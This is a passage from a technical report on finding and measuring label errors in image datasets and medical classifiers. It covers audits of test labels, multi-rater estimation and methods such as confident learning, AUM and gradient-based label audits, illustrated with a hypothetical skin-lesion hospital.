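The measured accuracy of 80% was therefore 6.4 points too low. If clinic A's figure of 90% is correct, the gap between the clinics shrinks from 10 points to 3.6. But the 90% was also measured against recorded labels, so clinic A's labels need the same audit.

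Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, apply this method to each cell of the two-by-two table, which gives error rates by class. Suppose the 200 photographs above include 50 from each cell:

| Recorded label | Prediction | Share of test set | Truly malignant, of 50 | Malignant lesions as share of test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | Malignant | 40% | 49 | 39.2% |
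| Malignant | Benign | 10% | 40 | 8.0% |
| Benign | Malignant | 10% | 30 | 6.0% |
| Benign | Benign | 40% | 1 | 0.8% |

The last column sums to 54%, the share of lesions that are malignant. The model detects 45.2 of those 54 percentage points, a sensitivity of 84%, and staff correctly record 47.2, or 87%. The same calculation for benign lesions gives 90% for the model and 94% for staff. These percentages estimate C and T, the error tables that the confusion matrix could not separate, without requiring the model's errors to be independent of the staff's.

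### Why agreements need checking too

Sending the panel only the disagreements, where one of the two answers is certainly wrong, would miss the photographs on which the label and the model are both wrong. The hospital would then assume that all 800 agreements are correct and put the model's accuracy at 80% + 0.2 × 40% = 88% and the label error at 8%. Both figures are too favourable by 1.6 points, the share of photographs with these shared errors. If the panel had found 10 shared errors among the 100 agreements instead of 2, true accuracy would be 80%, but an audit of only the disagreements would still give 88%.

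Developers of medical tests call this practice discrepant resolution. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2007 *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* warns against it. In its worked example, a new test and an older one agree on 211 of 220 patients. Rechecking the nine disagreements and correcting the older test's results raises the apparent agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%, and the new test seems to detect 45 of 46 cases. Testing all 220 patients with a reference test would show that both tests missed the same six cases and that the new test detects only 44 of 51.

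Corrections of this kind can only raise the score. According to the guidance, even a coin flip would do so. Settling clinic B's 200 disagreements this way would raise the model's accuracy to about 90%.

Checking the disagreements against a reference standard shows whether the labels or the model are right more often. At clinic B, the label was right in 60 of the 100 disagreements, so the labels are more reliable than the model. According to the FDA, the hospital must also check at least some agreements to estimate either error rate. Some laboratories avoid the problem by keeping the recheck separate from the main comparison. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, an independent laboratory retested the disputed samples without knowing the original results, and the researchers left their main comparison unchanged.

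### How precise is the result?

A group with weight w, in which the panel finds a share p of errors among n photographs, adds w² · p(1 − p)/n to the variance. For clinic B's label error this gives

0.2² × 0.40 × 0.60/100 + 0.8² × 0.02 × 0.98/100 ≈ 0.00022

The standard error is 1.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about 6.7% to 12.5%. The model's accuracy on this test set has the same margin of error, so its interval is 83.5% to 89.3%. The margin is slightly wider for future patients, because the 20% share of disagreements is itself an estimate.

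More than half of the variance comes from the agreements, where the panel found only two errors in 100. That result is compatible with a true rate of 0.2% to 7%, so shared errors could affect 0.2% to 5.6% of the test set. With so few errors, the interval above is only approximate.

Dividing the photographs into groups still saves work, because a plain random sample would need about 390 photographs to estimate the label error as precisely. In a hypothetical example by Hawkins and colleagues, 800 reference tests spread over the four cells gave as much information about sensitivity as 1,450 tests without grouping.

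A fixed number of checks is best divided in proportion to each group's size times the standard deviation within it. Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) use this rule in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* to choose what to check next, updating their estimates after every answer. For clinic B, the rule would assign 93 checks to disagreements and 107 to agreements, so the equal split was nearly ideal.

An ordinary 95% interval is wrong more than 5% of the time if the auditor recalculates it after every batch and stops once it looks narrow enough, as auditors are often tempted to do. Lin and colleagues construct intervals that remain valid no matter when the auditor stops. On 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, they typically needed 603 expert checks to estimate the error rate to within two percentage points, whereas an earlier method with the same guarantee needed 4,021.

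*SynthAVE* (2026) reports a real audit of this form, on labels for products in online shops. The disagreement group made up 11% of the data. Auditors overturned 67% of its labels and 2.4% of those in the agreement group, for an error rate of 9.5% when weighted by group size. After a single expert relabelled all the disagreements, the rate was 2.1%, all of it from the agreement group. Because only one expert did the relabelling, the audit could not measure how often the expert was wrong.

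### When the panel is unsure or wrong

Clinic B's audit has the same weakness. If the panel misjudges 2% of the photographs on which the label and model are both right, it will report about two shared errors per 100 agreements even if there are none. A second panel could recheck the agreements that the first panel overturned and some that it upheld.

Dim photographs are a harder problem, because the panel sees the same poor picture as everyone else. Experts may also be less reliable on darker skin. Letting them answer "cannot tell" is better than forcing a guess. Calculating the result twice, with the undecided labels counted first as right and then as wrong, then gives a range. Five undecided photographs among the 100 agreements would widen that range by four percentage points. The range can be much wider when more labels are undecided. Guo had one person check 200 images from ImageNet-A,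 a set of photographs chosen because a classifier failed on them. The annotator could not decide on 60, so the share of wrong labels could be anywhere from 7% to 37%.

For these photographs the hospital needs different evidence, such as a new examination of the patient. It can't biopsy every harmless-looking mole just for an audit, but it could follow up the sampled patients and see which lesions change.

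A full panel is also expensive. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) describes a cheaper method, in which two people label every sampled item and an expert reviews only some of them. The expert can concentrate on items where the two disagree, but every item must have a known, non-zero chance of review. If the expert reviews one in five of the items where the two agree, each correction to those items counts five times. In simulations, adding the cheaper labels reduced the typical error of the estimates by 10–17% compared with using the expert's labels alone.

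### Label errors in well-known test sets

In 2021, Northcutt and colleagues examined ten widely used test sets, six of which contain images. For each, they used a model's predicted probabilities to estimate how often items of each class carried each label, and flagged the labels that the model's predictions most strongly contradicted. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged item (only a sample in the two largest datasets) and chose the recorded label, the model's alternative, both, or neither. The researchers counted the recorded label as wrong if fewer than three workers supported it.

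On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags. The resulting label error rates ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10.1% for QuickDraw, a collection of quick sketches. The rate for ImageNet was 5.8%.

These rates are lower bounds because the workers never saw the unflagged items. When experts examined 1,000 unflagged ImageNet images, they found fault with 16% of the labels. Unflagged images make up 89% of the set, so this adds about 14 points and brings the total close to 20%. More than half of these additional faults involved pictures that showed both the labelled object and another class. Excluding such pictures, the experts' figures imply that roughly 9% of ImageNet's labels are wrong.

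*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes the more thorough of the two full relabellings that Guo used, done by seven trained annotators. It reports that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, including the labels of the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. Another third of the images show several classes. The annotators had to repeatedly revise their guidelines and class definitions as they found new borderline cases. Guo found that the two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images, so even careful relabelling may be open to dispute.

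Wrong test labels can favour large models over small ones. Northcutt and colleagues measured this by ranking 34 models on the 1,428 ImageNet images for which crowd workers agreed on a class other than the original label. NASNet, a large network, ranked first against the original labels and 29th against the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. The ranking on the whole test set hardly changed, because these images were only 2.9% of those with a clear label. The researchers calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if that share reached 9%.

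The selection of those images probably exaggerated the reversal for some models. An image entered the group only if workers accepted the alternative derived from a ResNet-50's predictions, which gave that network and similar ones an advantage. The full relabelling avoids this particular problem and shows a similar pattern:

| Model | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, new labels | Accuracy on single-class images whose original label was wrong |
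|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 (trained on ImageNet's labels) | 91.3% | 91.4% | 35.6% |
| EfficientNetV2 (trained on ImageNet's labels) | 87.1% | 88.2% | 36.7% |
| SigLIP 2 (trained on images with captions) | 85.8% | 88.4% | 43.0% |
| GPT-5.4 (general-purpose model) | 72.5% | 77.6% | 46.1% |

The models trained on ImageNet's labels score highest or close to highest overall against the new labels, but they do worst on the images that the original annotators mislabelled, probably because they have learned some of those annotators' habits. However, the people who made the new labels could see suggestions from a model trained on captions. This may have biased the new labels towards other models trained on captions, such as SigLIP 2.

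Once such relabelled data exist, a program can sort a model's errors automatically, as Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) did for 962 models in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*. Their program first accepts predictions that are correct under an overlapping class name, such as "tusker" for an African elephant, or that name another object in the picture. Unlabelled second objects alone explained up to 60% of a model's apparent errors. The program then looks for confusion between closely related classes, objects that belong to none of the classes, unusual examples, and objects that the model may have inferred from their usual surroundings. It assigns each error to the mildest category that fits and treats the rest as serious failures.

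Peychev and colleagues found that the share of serious failures falls quickly as accuracy rises. The program may understate that share because it always chooses the mildest explanation. It also relies on lists that people have already made of the objects in the images, so it can't find wrong labels at a clinic without such lists.

### Combining several imperfect raters

A hospital without a panel may still have labels from several doctors for the same photographs. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. Every rater r has a table like T, whose entry e^r_ij is the probability that rater r answers j when the true class is i. Starting from a rough guess such as the majority vote, the algorithm alternates between two steps, which the documentation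 for Toloka's *DawidSkene* sets out:

1. Estimate the probability of each true class for every image, using the current error tables. If rater r answered j_r, this probability is proportional to π_i · Πᵣ e^r_{i,j_r}, where π_i is the proportion of class i.
2. Recalculate the error tables and class proportions from these probabilities.

Suppose, with invented figures, that half the lesions are malignant, one doctor is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The first doctor labels a lesion "malignant" and the other two label it "benign". These answers have probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the lesion is malignant and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it is benign. The lesion is therefore malignant with probability 80%, even though most of the doctors called it benign. In the second step, it counts as 0.8 of a malignant lesion and 0.2 of a benign one in each doctor's table.

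With two classes, three raters' labels give seven independent numbers, enough to solve for the seven unknowns: two error rates per rater and the share of malignant lesions. Two raters give too few numbers, which is why clinic B's confusion matrix had several explanations. Hui and Walter's 1980 solution is to apply the same two tests in two populations with different shares of disease. This gives six numbers for six unknowns if each test's error rates are the same in both populations. Clinic B's recorded labels and the model's predictions could serve as the two tests. Both methods also require the raters to do better than chance, because otherwise the same data would fit with the classes swapped.

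Both methods also assume that raters err independently given the true class, which Hawkins and colleagues call "a highly questionable assumption in most cases". The assumption fails when a poor photograph misleads more than one rater. Suppose, in another invented case, that staff and model are each wrong on 10% of both malignant and benign lesions, and that half of each one's errors are on the same dim pictures. Malignant lesions make up 50% of one population and 10% of the other. In each population, the label and prediction disagree on 10% of the images, equally in both directions. If the errors were independent, a shared error rate a would have to satisfy a(1 − a) = 0.05, which gives a = 5.3%. That solution fits all six numbers exactly, so the hospital cannot tell from the data that the true error rates are almost twice as high.

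With four or more raters, the pattern of their agreement provides more numbers than the model has unknowns, so a poor fit can show that the raters share errors. But the FDA cautions that different models of this kind can fit the same data equally well and give very different error rates, and it recommends reporting the range. It helps more to choose raters who are likely to make mistakes for different reasons, such as a doctor who saw the patient and another who saw only the photograph. The hospital should not include the classifier's own vote in a consensus label and then score the classifier against that label, because this would inflate its measured accuracy.

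### Vision-language models as raters

Vision-language models, which can answer written questions about images, are a cheap source of additional labels. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), annotators reconsidered ImageNet images for which the answer from GPT-4o, an older model, differed from their new labels. They saw the competing answers without knowing the sources, and in about half of the cases they adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own. Such a model is therefore useful for finding doubtful labels, but it can't replace the annotators, and reviewing only the disagreements misses any mistakes that the model and the annotators share.

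Guo tested two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and counted a label as wrong only if both models rejected it. On random ImageNet images, 68% of the labels they rejected were wrong, and they caught 47% of all wrong labels. On images that many classifiers had failed on, these figures were 86% and 68%. On ImageNet-A, however, the models caught only one of the 14 wrong labels that the human annotator found. Correcting the models' count with error rates measured on other ImageNet images gave an estimate of 0–3% wrong labels, whereas the annotator found 10%. A hospital could be misled in the same way if it measured such a model's error rates on clinic A's bright photographs and used them to estimate the share of wrong labels at clinic B.

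Agreement between two models is also weaker evidence than agreement between two independent opinions. Volkov and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 and a version of SigLIP 2 as a pair with uncorrelated errors, but when both models chose the same class for an ImageNet image, the new labels contradicted them 4.7% of the time. If the models agree on about two thirds of the images, as they do on a similar test set, they choose the same wrong class for about 3% of all images. Their separate error rates are 22% and 11%, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 2.5% of images, and they would seldom choose the same wrong class out of 1,000. Some of the apparent shared errors may be mistakes in the new labels, but the models' errors evidently overlap.

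Peychev and colleagues cite earlier studies that similarly found that ordinary classifiers repeat one another's errors more than their accuracy would predict. In one of those studies, the errors of people and neural networks overlapped little more than would be expected by chance. This suggests adding a human rater rather than another model, at least for everyday photographs.

The hospital can still use a vision-language model safely if it compares the model's verdicts with the panel's on a random sample. Suppose the model rejects 14% of clinic B's 1,000 labels. In a random sample of 200 of them, it rejects 15% and the panel rejects 11%. The model's rate is four points too high in the sample, so the corrected estimate is that 10% of all 1,000 labels are wrong. Chew and Williams use a more general version of this correction, which needs no assumption about how the raters' errors are related.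 A poor model makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as the panel is right.

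## How can wrong training labels be found and shown to matter?

Correcting clinic B's test labels improves the measurement but doesn't change the model. Any labelling mistakes the model has learned come from clinic A's training labels, and a training set is usually too large for a panel to check in full. Researchers have therefore developed methods that rank training labels by how doubtful they look, so that experts can check the most doubtful first. Most of these methods rely on wrong labels being hard to predict from the other labelled images. Some measure this difficulty using predictions on images held out of training, while others use records of the training run or the finished model.

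### Predictions on held-out images

A flexible network may have memorised the labels it trained on, so its agreement with them proves little. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, get around this by using predictions from models that never trained on the label in question. Their method has four steps:

1. Split the training set into, say, four parts. Train a model on three of them and predict the fourth, and repeat until every image has a predicted probability for each class.
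2. For each class j, calculate a threshold t_j, the average predicted probability of j among the images labelled j.
3. Count an image labelled i as belonging to class j if its predicted probability of j is at least t_j. If several classes qualify, choose the most probable one. If none does, leave the image out.
4. Scale up each row of the resulting table so that its total equals the number of images with that label.

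Suppose, with invented figures, that clinic A has 1,000 training photographs, and that the thresholds are 70% for "malignant" and 90% for "benign". The third step gives these counts:

| Recorded label | Counted as malignant | Counted as benign | Left out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 120 | 30 | 50 | 200 |
| Benign | 32 | 608 | 160 | 800 |

Scaling turns the 30 into 40 (30/150 × 200) and the 32 into 40 (32/640 × 800), so an estimated 80 labels (8%) are wrong. The scaled table also gives an estimate of the noise transition matrix T. By this estimate, staff recorded 40 of 200 malignant lesions (20%) as benign and 40 of 800 benign ones (5%) as malignant. The panel would start with the 62 photographs that the method counted in a class other than their label.

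Separate thresholds are useful because models tend to be less sure of some classes than of others. For example, a model might give a photograph labelled "malignant" a 60% probability of being benign. A method that chose the more likely class would flag the label, but confident learning wouldn't, because 60% is low compared with the 90% that the model typically gives to photographs labelled "benign".

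Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang prove that the method finds every wrong label and flags no correct ones if the noise is class-dependent, each label is more common among images of its own class than among those of any other, and no image qualifies for two classes. The predicted probabilities can be wrong as long as the errors don't move them across a threshold.

The first condition is the one that may not hold in a clinic. If doctors at clinic A regularly record melanomas with little pigment as benign, all four models will learn the same mistake, and their predictions will match the wrong labels. Even on everyday photographs, the flags can differ from people's judgement. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the label errors confident learning identified in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, did not match well with those that people recognised.

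### The record of a training run

Networks usually learn the common pattern before they memorise exceptions, so when a network learns a label is also evidence of whether the label is wrong. *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measures this with the raw scores a network gives each class before converting them into probabilities. The margin of an image is the score of its recorded class minus the highest score of any other class. The area under the margin (AUM) is the image's average margin over all epochs, or passes through the training data.

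If a photograph of a bird carries the label "dog", the image itself pushes the network towards "dog" at every step, while all the correctly labelled birds push it towards "bird". The birds win for most of the run. The invented margins below show why the average is more informative than the final value:

| Training image | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
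| Typical, correct label | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 4.6 |
| Rare, correct label | −2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Wrong label | −4 | −3 | −2 | 1 | 3 | −1.0 |

By the fifth epoch, the network predicts the recorded label for all three images.

Zero does not work as a general cut-off. In CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, up to 40% of correctly labelled images had a negative average when 40% of the labels were wrong. Pleiss and colleagues therefore move a random share of the training images into an invented extra class, where their labels are certain to be wrong. They set the cut-off so that 99% of these images fall below it, and flag every other image below it. They stop the run about halfway, before the network has memorised much, and repeat it with different images in the extra class to check the first ones.

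Many medical images are correctly labelled but hard to classify. In *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for a measure that separates these images from mislabelled ones. They began with entropy, which is high when a network spreads its probability over several classes. In skin images, entropy usually fell during training for correct labels and stayed high for wrong ones. But they show a mole mislabelled "melanoma" and a correctly labelled mole that was hard to classify, and the two have almost the same entropy curves. The difference was that the network's predictions kept differing from the wrong label but eventually matched the correct one.

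Their May 2026 measure therefore adds up the prediction's entropy across epochs, counting it as positive when the prediction matches the label and negative when it doesn't. Oddly, a confident prediction that contradicts the label counts for less than a hesitant one. With two classes, a prediction that gives 95% probability to the class other than the label contributes −0.20, and one that gives it 60% contributes −0.67.

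To test it, the researchers changed labels in a set of 10,015 skin-lesion images in seven categories, mostly to classes that a trained network tends to confuse with the original ones. They report F1, which combines the share of flags that are right (precision) with the share of wrong labels found (recall). The table's second column, calculated for this report as a comparison, shows the F1 from flagging every image.

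| Wrong labels | Flag everything | Confident learning | AUM | Signed entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 38% | 43% | 48% |
| 20% | 33% | 43% | 57% | 59% |
| 50% | 67% | 43% | 71% | 80% |

Signed entropy did best throughout, but 48% is a poor score. If precision and recall were equal, about half of the flags would be false and about half of the errors would be missed. At 50% noise, confident learning did worse than flagging everything. Scores were higher on real errors in chest X-ray labels that a program had extracted from written reports, with 84% for signed entropy, 80% for AUM and 69% for confident learning. Signed entropy assumes that each image has one correct label, so it was not designed for ambiguous photographs.

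### Auditing a finished model

A hospital that bought its classifier, or didn't keep the record of its training, can't use these methods without retraining it. Li, Fan and colleagues introduced the label-swap audit, which needs only the finished model and its labelled training images, in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (November 2026). The audit uses gradients, which measure how much the model's loss (the penalty that training is meant to reduce) for one image and one label would change with each parameter.

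The audit takes the absolute values of the gradient in the last few blocks of the network and divides them by their sum. This "allocation" shows which parameters would have to change to fit the label, but not by how much. The audit then proceeds as follows:

1. Average the allocations of all the images with each recorded label.
2. For an image with recorded label y, find the other class, a, whose average its allocation resembles most.
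3. Recalculate the image's allocation as if its label were a.
4. Flag the image if the new allocation fits class a better than the old one fitted class y. The fit is the similarity to that class's average minus the highest similarity to any other.

The rule needs no cut-off, and a serves as the proposed correction.

Memorising a label makes its loss and its gradient very small, which is why most other scores fail on a finished model. With two classes, the gradient of the loss is

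−(1 − p) · ∇(s_y − s_other)

where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded label, s is the raw score of a class and ∇ denotes the gradient. As p rises from 0.9 to 0.999, the first factor shrinks a hundredfold. Dividing by the sum cancels it and leaves the pattern in the second factor. With more classes, s_other becomes a weighted average of the other scores.

The remaining pattern depends on both the image's content and its label. In the version of the classifier that names lesion types, the pattern for a melanoma recorded as a mole resembles neither the average mole's, because the content differs, nor the average melanoma's, because the label differs. Changing the label to melanoma makes the pattern resemble those of the other melanomas. The algebra shows only that memorisation does not hide the pattern by shrinking it. Experiments were needed to show that the pattern still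 indicates the true class.

In the main experiments, Li, Fan and colleagues took two pretrained networks and trained them further on wrongly labelled images until the networks reproduced 99–100% of the wrong labels. One test used CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 that people relabelled, with its noisiest set of labels, 40% of which are wrong. The allocations separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUC of 0.94–0.96, where AUC is the chance that a random wrong label is ranked as more suspicious than a random right one. The loss, the size of the gradient, and self-influence (an estimate of how much an item's own loss depends on having trained on it) reached only 0.73–0.76.

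The evidence is weaker for a classifier with only two classes. Swapping the label then only reverses the sign of s_y − s_other, which the audit ignores. Steps 3 and 4 therefore add nothing, and the rule flags an image whenever its allocation looks more like the other class's average. The image experiments all had at least ten classes. The two-class experiments used text and had an average AUC of about 0.65 to 0.71, although text with three or four classes was not much easier. The hospital would be closer to the tested conditions if it audited the version that names lesion types.

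The audit can also run without the photographs leaving the clinic. With ten classes, the clinic would calculate 24 numbers per image and send only those. A network trained to reconstruct the images from these numbers got no closer to the originals than the average image of each class.

### High training accuracy does not mean clean labels

The same experiments show how misleading a model's agreement with its training labels can be. The table gives the share of wrong labels in the sample of 5,000 images and the estimates from two simple counts for one of the networks. The last three columns contain the readings.

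| Training labels | Truly wrong | Model disagrees, after 2 epochs | Model disagrees, after 40 epochs | Label-swap audit, after 40 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, correct labels | 0% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10N, mildest human noise | 8.3% | 9.1% | 0.0% | 4.5% |
| CIFAR-10N, heaviest human noise | 39.4% | 39.5% | 0.6% | 28.9% |
| CIFAR-10, heavy random noise | 58.4% | 61.0% | 1.9% | 54.8% |
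| CIFAR-100N, human noise | 41.3% | 42.0% | 0.0% | 19.2% |

If clinic A's model matches 99.9% of its training labels, that is almost no evidence that the labels are right. A much better check is to save a copy of the model after the first few epochs and measure the share of labels it disagrees with, which was close to the true share of wrong labels in all these cases. This estimate can be too high, however, if the model has not yet learned the task. The early model disagreed with 8.8% of the labels on correctly labelled CIFAR-100 images, and with 27% in a smaller set where 5% of the labels were wrong.

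The audit's count is usually too low because its recall is usually lower than its precision, and the number of images it flags equals the number of wrong labels times recall divided by precision. On the heaviest human noise in CIFAR-10N, where 39.4% of labels are wrong, the audit found 72% of the wrong labels and 97% of its flags were right, so it flagged about 29% of the images (39.4% × 0.72/0.97). Li, Fan and colleagues therefore treat the count as a lower bound. It was one in their image experiments once the models had memorised the labels, but this isn't guaranteed. In one run on a two-class text task, the audit flagged 47% of the labels when 39% were wrong.

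They also compared the audit with confident learning in 11 settings with noisy labels. The two ranked labels about equally well, with an average AUC of 0.969 for confident learning and 0.958 for the audit. Confident learning came closer to the true number of errors, flagging 93% as many labels as were wrong, against 74% for the audit. Its flags were less precise, at 85% against 94%. It also needed four more training runs and about 23 minutes of computing, while the audit took 14 seconds. Confident learning was clearly better when each image had one random person's label and 5% of the labels were wrong, which may be the setting closest to a careful clinic. It estimated that 4.1% of the labels were wrong, while the audit estimated 1.4%.

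The ranking reversed when the researchers changed 40% of the labels in CIFAR-100 to a similar class, with an AUC of 0.94 for the audit and 0.69 for confident learning. Still, the audit mostly misses wrong labels when the classes are easy to confuse. On the human labels of CIFAR-100N, it found 54% of the errors between unrelated groups of classes but only 28% of those within a group, such as one kind of tree labeled as another. In a test with 1,000 species of plants and animals, it caught 97% of the wrong labels when the wrong species was chosen at random, but only 49% when it was a close relative. At clinic A, the audit would probably catch spreadsheet errors but miss many cases of melanoma recorded as moles, which are the more dangerous errors.

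A model that never trained on clinic A's labels can't have learned its doctors' habits from them. In *An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets*, Srikanth, Irvin and colleagues (2023) tested CLIP, a network trained on images with captions. They flagged every image for which CLIP scored a different class name above the given label. When 60% of the labels were wrong but plausible, this worked better than any method that learned from the labels. With 10% plausible errors in CIFAR-100, it was the worst method, with an F1 of 33% against 62% for the best. An outside model is useful when a large share of the labels are wrong, provided it recognizes the classes well enough.

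### Flagged labels that are correct

All these scores measure how poorly a label fits what the model learned from other images. Even a correct label can fit poorly. The label on a melanoma with almost no pigment does because there are few like it, and the label on the only dim photograph in a bright training set may because the photograph looks different. Two labels may fit an ambiguous image equally badly. Overlapping classes can also cause a poor fit. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang estimated that 645 ImageNet pictures of missiles had the label "projectile", a broader term for the same thing.

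The number of such false alarms depends on how rare errors are. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of 10,000 training labels are wrong and that a method flags 80% of the wrong labels and 5% of the correct ones. It flags 400 wrong labels and 475 correct ones. If the hospital deletes all 875 images, it loses more correctly labeled images than mislabeled ones, and many of the correctly labeled ones may show rare cancers.

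Seedat and colleagues examined this problem with H-CAT, a benchmark that tests 13 methods on eight kinds of difficulty, in over 14,000 set-ups. They took datasets with few label errors, mainly handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and planted one kind of difficulty at a time, such as wrong labels, added noise, images from an unrelated dataset, or images shifted or enlarged to look atypical. They then measured how well each method's scores picked out the planted items.

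Methods that track the network's confidence during training, including AUM, were the best overall and among the most consistent between runs. Random wrong labels and images from an unrelated dataset were much easier to find than atypical images or wrong labels that depended on the image. All the methods became less reliable as the share of planted items approached half.

No method could identify why an item was difficult. If a method finds wrong labels when only labels are wrong, and unusual images when only images are unusual, it gives both a high score when they occur together. Seedat and colleagues recommend methods based on the distance between images mainly for changes in the images. Yet they found that one of these methods, which compares each image with the typical example of its class, also detected image-dependent labelling errors very well. They say that neither their toolkit nor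 the methods in it can identify which kind of difficulty a dataset contains. The 2026 comparisons tested only how well methods find wrong labels, so they do not show whether any method can separate the two kinds of difficulty.

Some signals respond to only one kind of fault. Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, found that self-influence detected random wrong labels well when more than about 10% of the labels were wrong. Self-influence and three related signals all failed to find corrupted images, or clothing pictures mixed into a set of digits. The network had learned to put all the clothing pictures in the class the researchers had assigned them, presumably because they looked alike and shared a label. A batch of dim photographs with the same wrong label could go unnoticed at clinic A for the same reason.

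A change in the images can also look like label noise. Li, Fan and colleagues added grainy noise to held-out images without changing the training labels. The model's rate of disagreement with the labels on those images then overstated the noise in the CIFAR-10 training set by 13–19 percentage points, and confident learning overstated it by up to 10 points. If the hospital applied a model trained on clinic A's bright photographs to clinic B's dim ones and counted how often it disagreed with the labels, the hospital could mistake a lighting problem for labeling errors.

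Flags are therefore best used to decide which photographs a panel reviews first. The panel should receive a mix of flagged photographs and randomly chosen ones that no method flagged, and judge them all without seeing their labels, as in an audit of test labels. The hospital then corrects any label the panel finds wrong and keeps correctly labelled photographs of rare lesions in the training set.

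### Testing whether wrong labels caused the errors

Suppose the panel confirms that 300 of clinic A's training labels are wrong. They may not be the cause of the model's mistakes at clinic B, since a network can tolerate many scattered label errors. To find out, the hospital has to correct the labels, retrain the model and see whether those mistakes disappear.

The hospital first collects images from clinic B that the model gets wrong according to reference labels. It then trains several new models on each version of the training set, each from a different random starting point (a "seed"). Here are invented averages over five seeds, for 80 such images:

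| Training set | Of the 80 errors, still wrong |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66 |
| 300 random images removed | 67 |
| The 300 wrongly labelled images removed | 46 |
| The 300 labels corrected | 40 |

The first row is important because the hospital selected these 80 images for being one model's errors. Another model trained on the same data gets some of them right by luck, in this case 14. If the hospital retrained only once, with corrected labels, and compared the result with the original 80 errors, it would credit the corrections with fixing 40 errors instead of 26. The remaining 40 errors need another explanation, such as dim light.

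Removing random images shows how much of the change comes from having less data. The random images should have the same mix of classes and conditions as the wrongly labelled ones. Otherwise, if most of the wrong labels are on dim photographs, removing them also changes how many dim photographs the model learns from. Correcting the labels instead avoids this problem, because the images stay the same. Further tests should check that the new models make no more errors on other images than before.

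Li, Fan and colleagues ran such a comparison for overall accuracy in 22 settings, each with five runs. They removed the images that their audit had flagged and retrained with the same settings and seed. Accuracy rose every time, by 11.5 points on average and by as much as 47. Removing the same number of random images changed it by between −1.7 and +1.8 points. These are some of the results for one of the networks:

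| Training labels | Wrong labels | Unchanged | Random images removed | Flagged images removed | All labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, one person per image | 5% | 96.6% | 96.7% | 97.0% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10N, mildest human noise | 9% | 94.6% | 94.7% | 96.3% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-10N, heaviest human noise | 40% | 72.1% | 73.0% | 89.1% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-100N, human noise | 40% | 68.9% | 68.9% | 75.7% | 90.8% |

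The last column shows how many points the model lost because of wrong labels. With 5% wrong labels, the loss was 1.5 points, and removing the flagged images recovered only 0.4. On CIFAR-100N, removing them recovered less than a third of a 22-point loss. A small improvement after automatic cleaning is therefore weak evidence that the labels are harmless, because the method may have missed the wrong labels that matter. The figures also suggest that a few per cent of wrong labels would seldom explain a ten-point drop on their own, at least on test images similar to the training set. Clinic B's photographs differ from the training set, so the effect there could be larger or smaller.

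Lower test error after removing images does not prove that their labels were wrong. Pleiss and colleagues randomly changed 20% of the labels in CIFAR-100. Retraining without exactly those images gave a test error of 35.5%, while retraining without the images that AUM flagged gave 34.5%. Some of the flagged images whose labels had not been changed were evidently harmful too, perhaps because they were ambiguous or already mislabeled.

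### Tracing errors back to training images

The hospital can also start from the mistakes at clinic B and look for the training images that caused them. It could leave out each training image in turn, retrain, and see whether the mistakes change, but this would take one training run per image. Influence methods instead use gradients or small updates to the model to estimate how leaving out an image would change the mistakes.

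Tanno, Pradier and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind*, update a trained network so that it gets a set of known failures right, with a penalty for moving far from the original parameters. They then look for training images that the updated network fits less well than before. The score of a training image is

r = log p(before) − log p(after)

where p is the probability that the network gives to the image's recorded label. If p falls from 0.9 to 0.6, r is about 0.41, and the image's label conflicts with the correct answers to the failures. A negative r means that the image supports those answers.

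To test the method, the researchers swapped labels between similar classes in the training data, such as 1 and 7 in handwritten digits, or cats and dogs in CIFAR-10. The networks' failures on test images were mostly in those classes. The researchers used half of the failures to find the responsible training images and kept the other half to test the repair. The images with the highest scores mostly had swapped labels. Removing them and training the network further corrected more of the held-out failures than removing random images did, without worsening performance on the rest of the test set. On the digits, removing about 1,000 images corrected more failures than removing every swapped label, so wrong labels were not the only harmful data.

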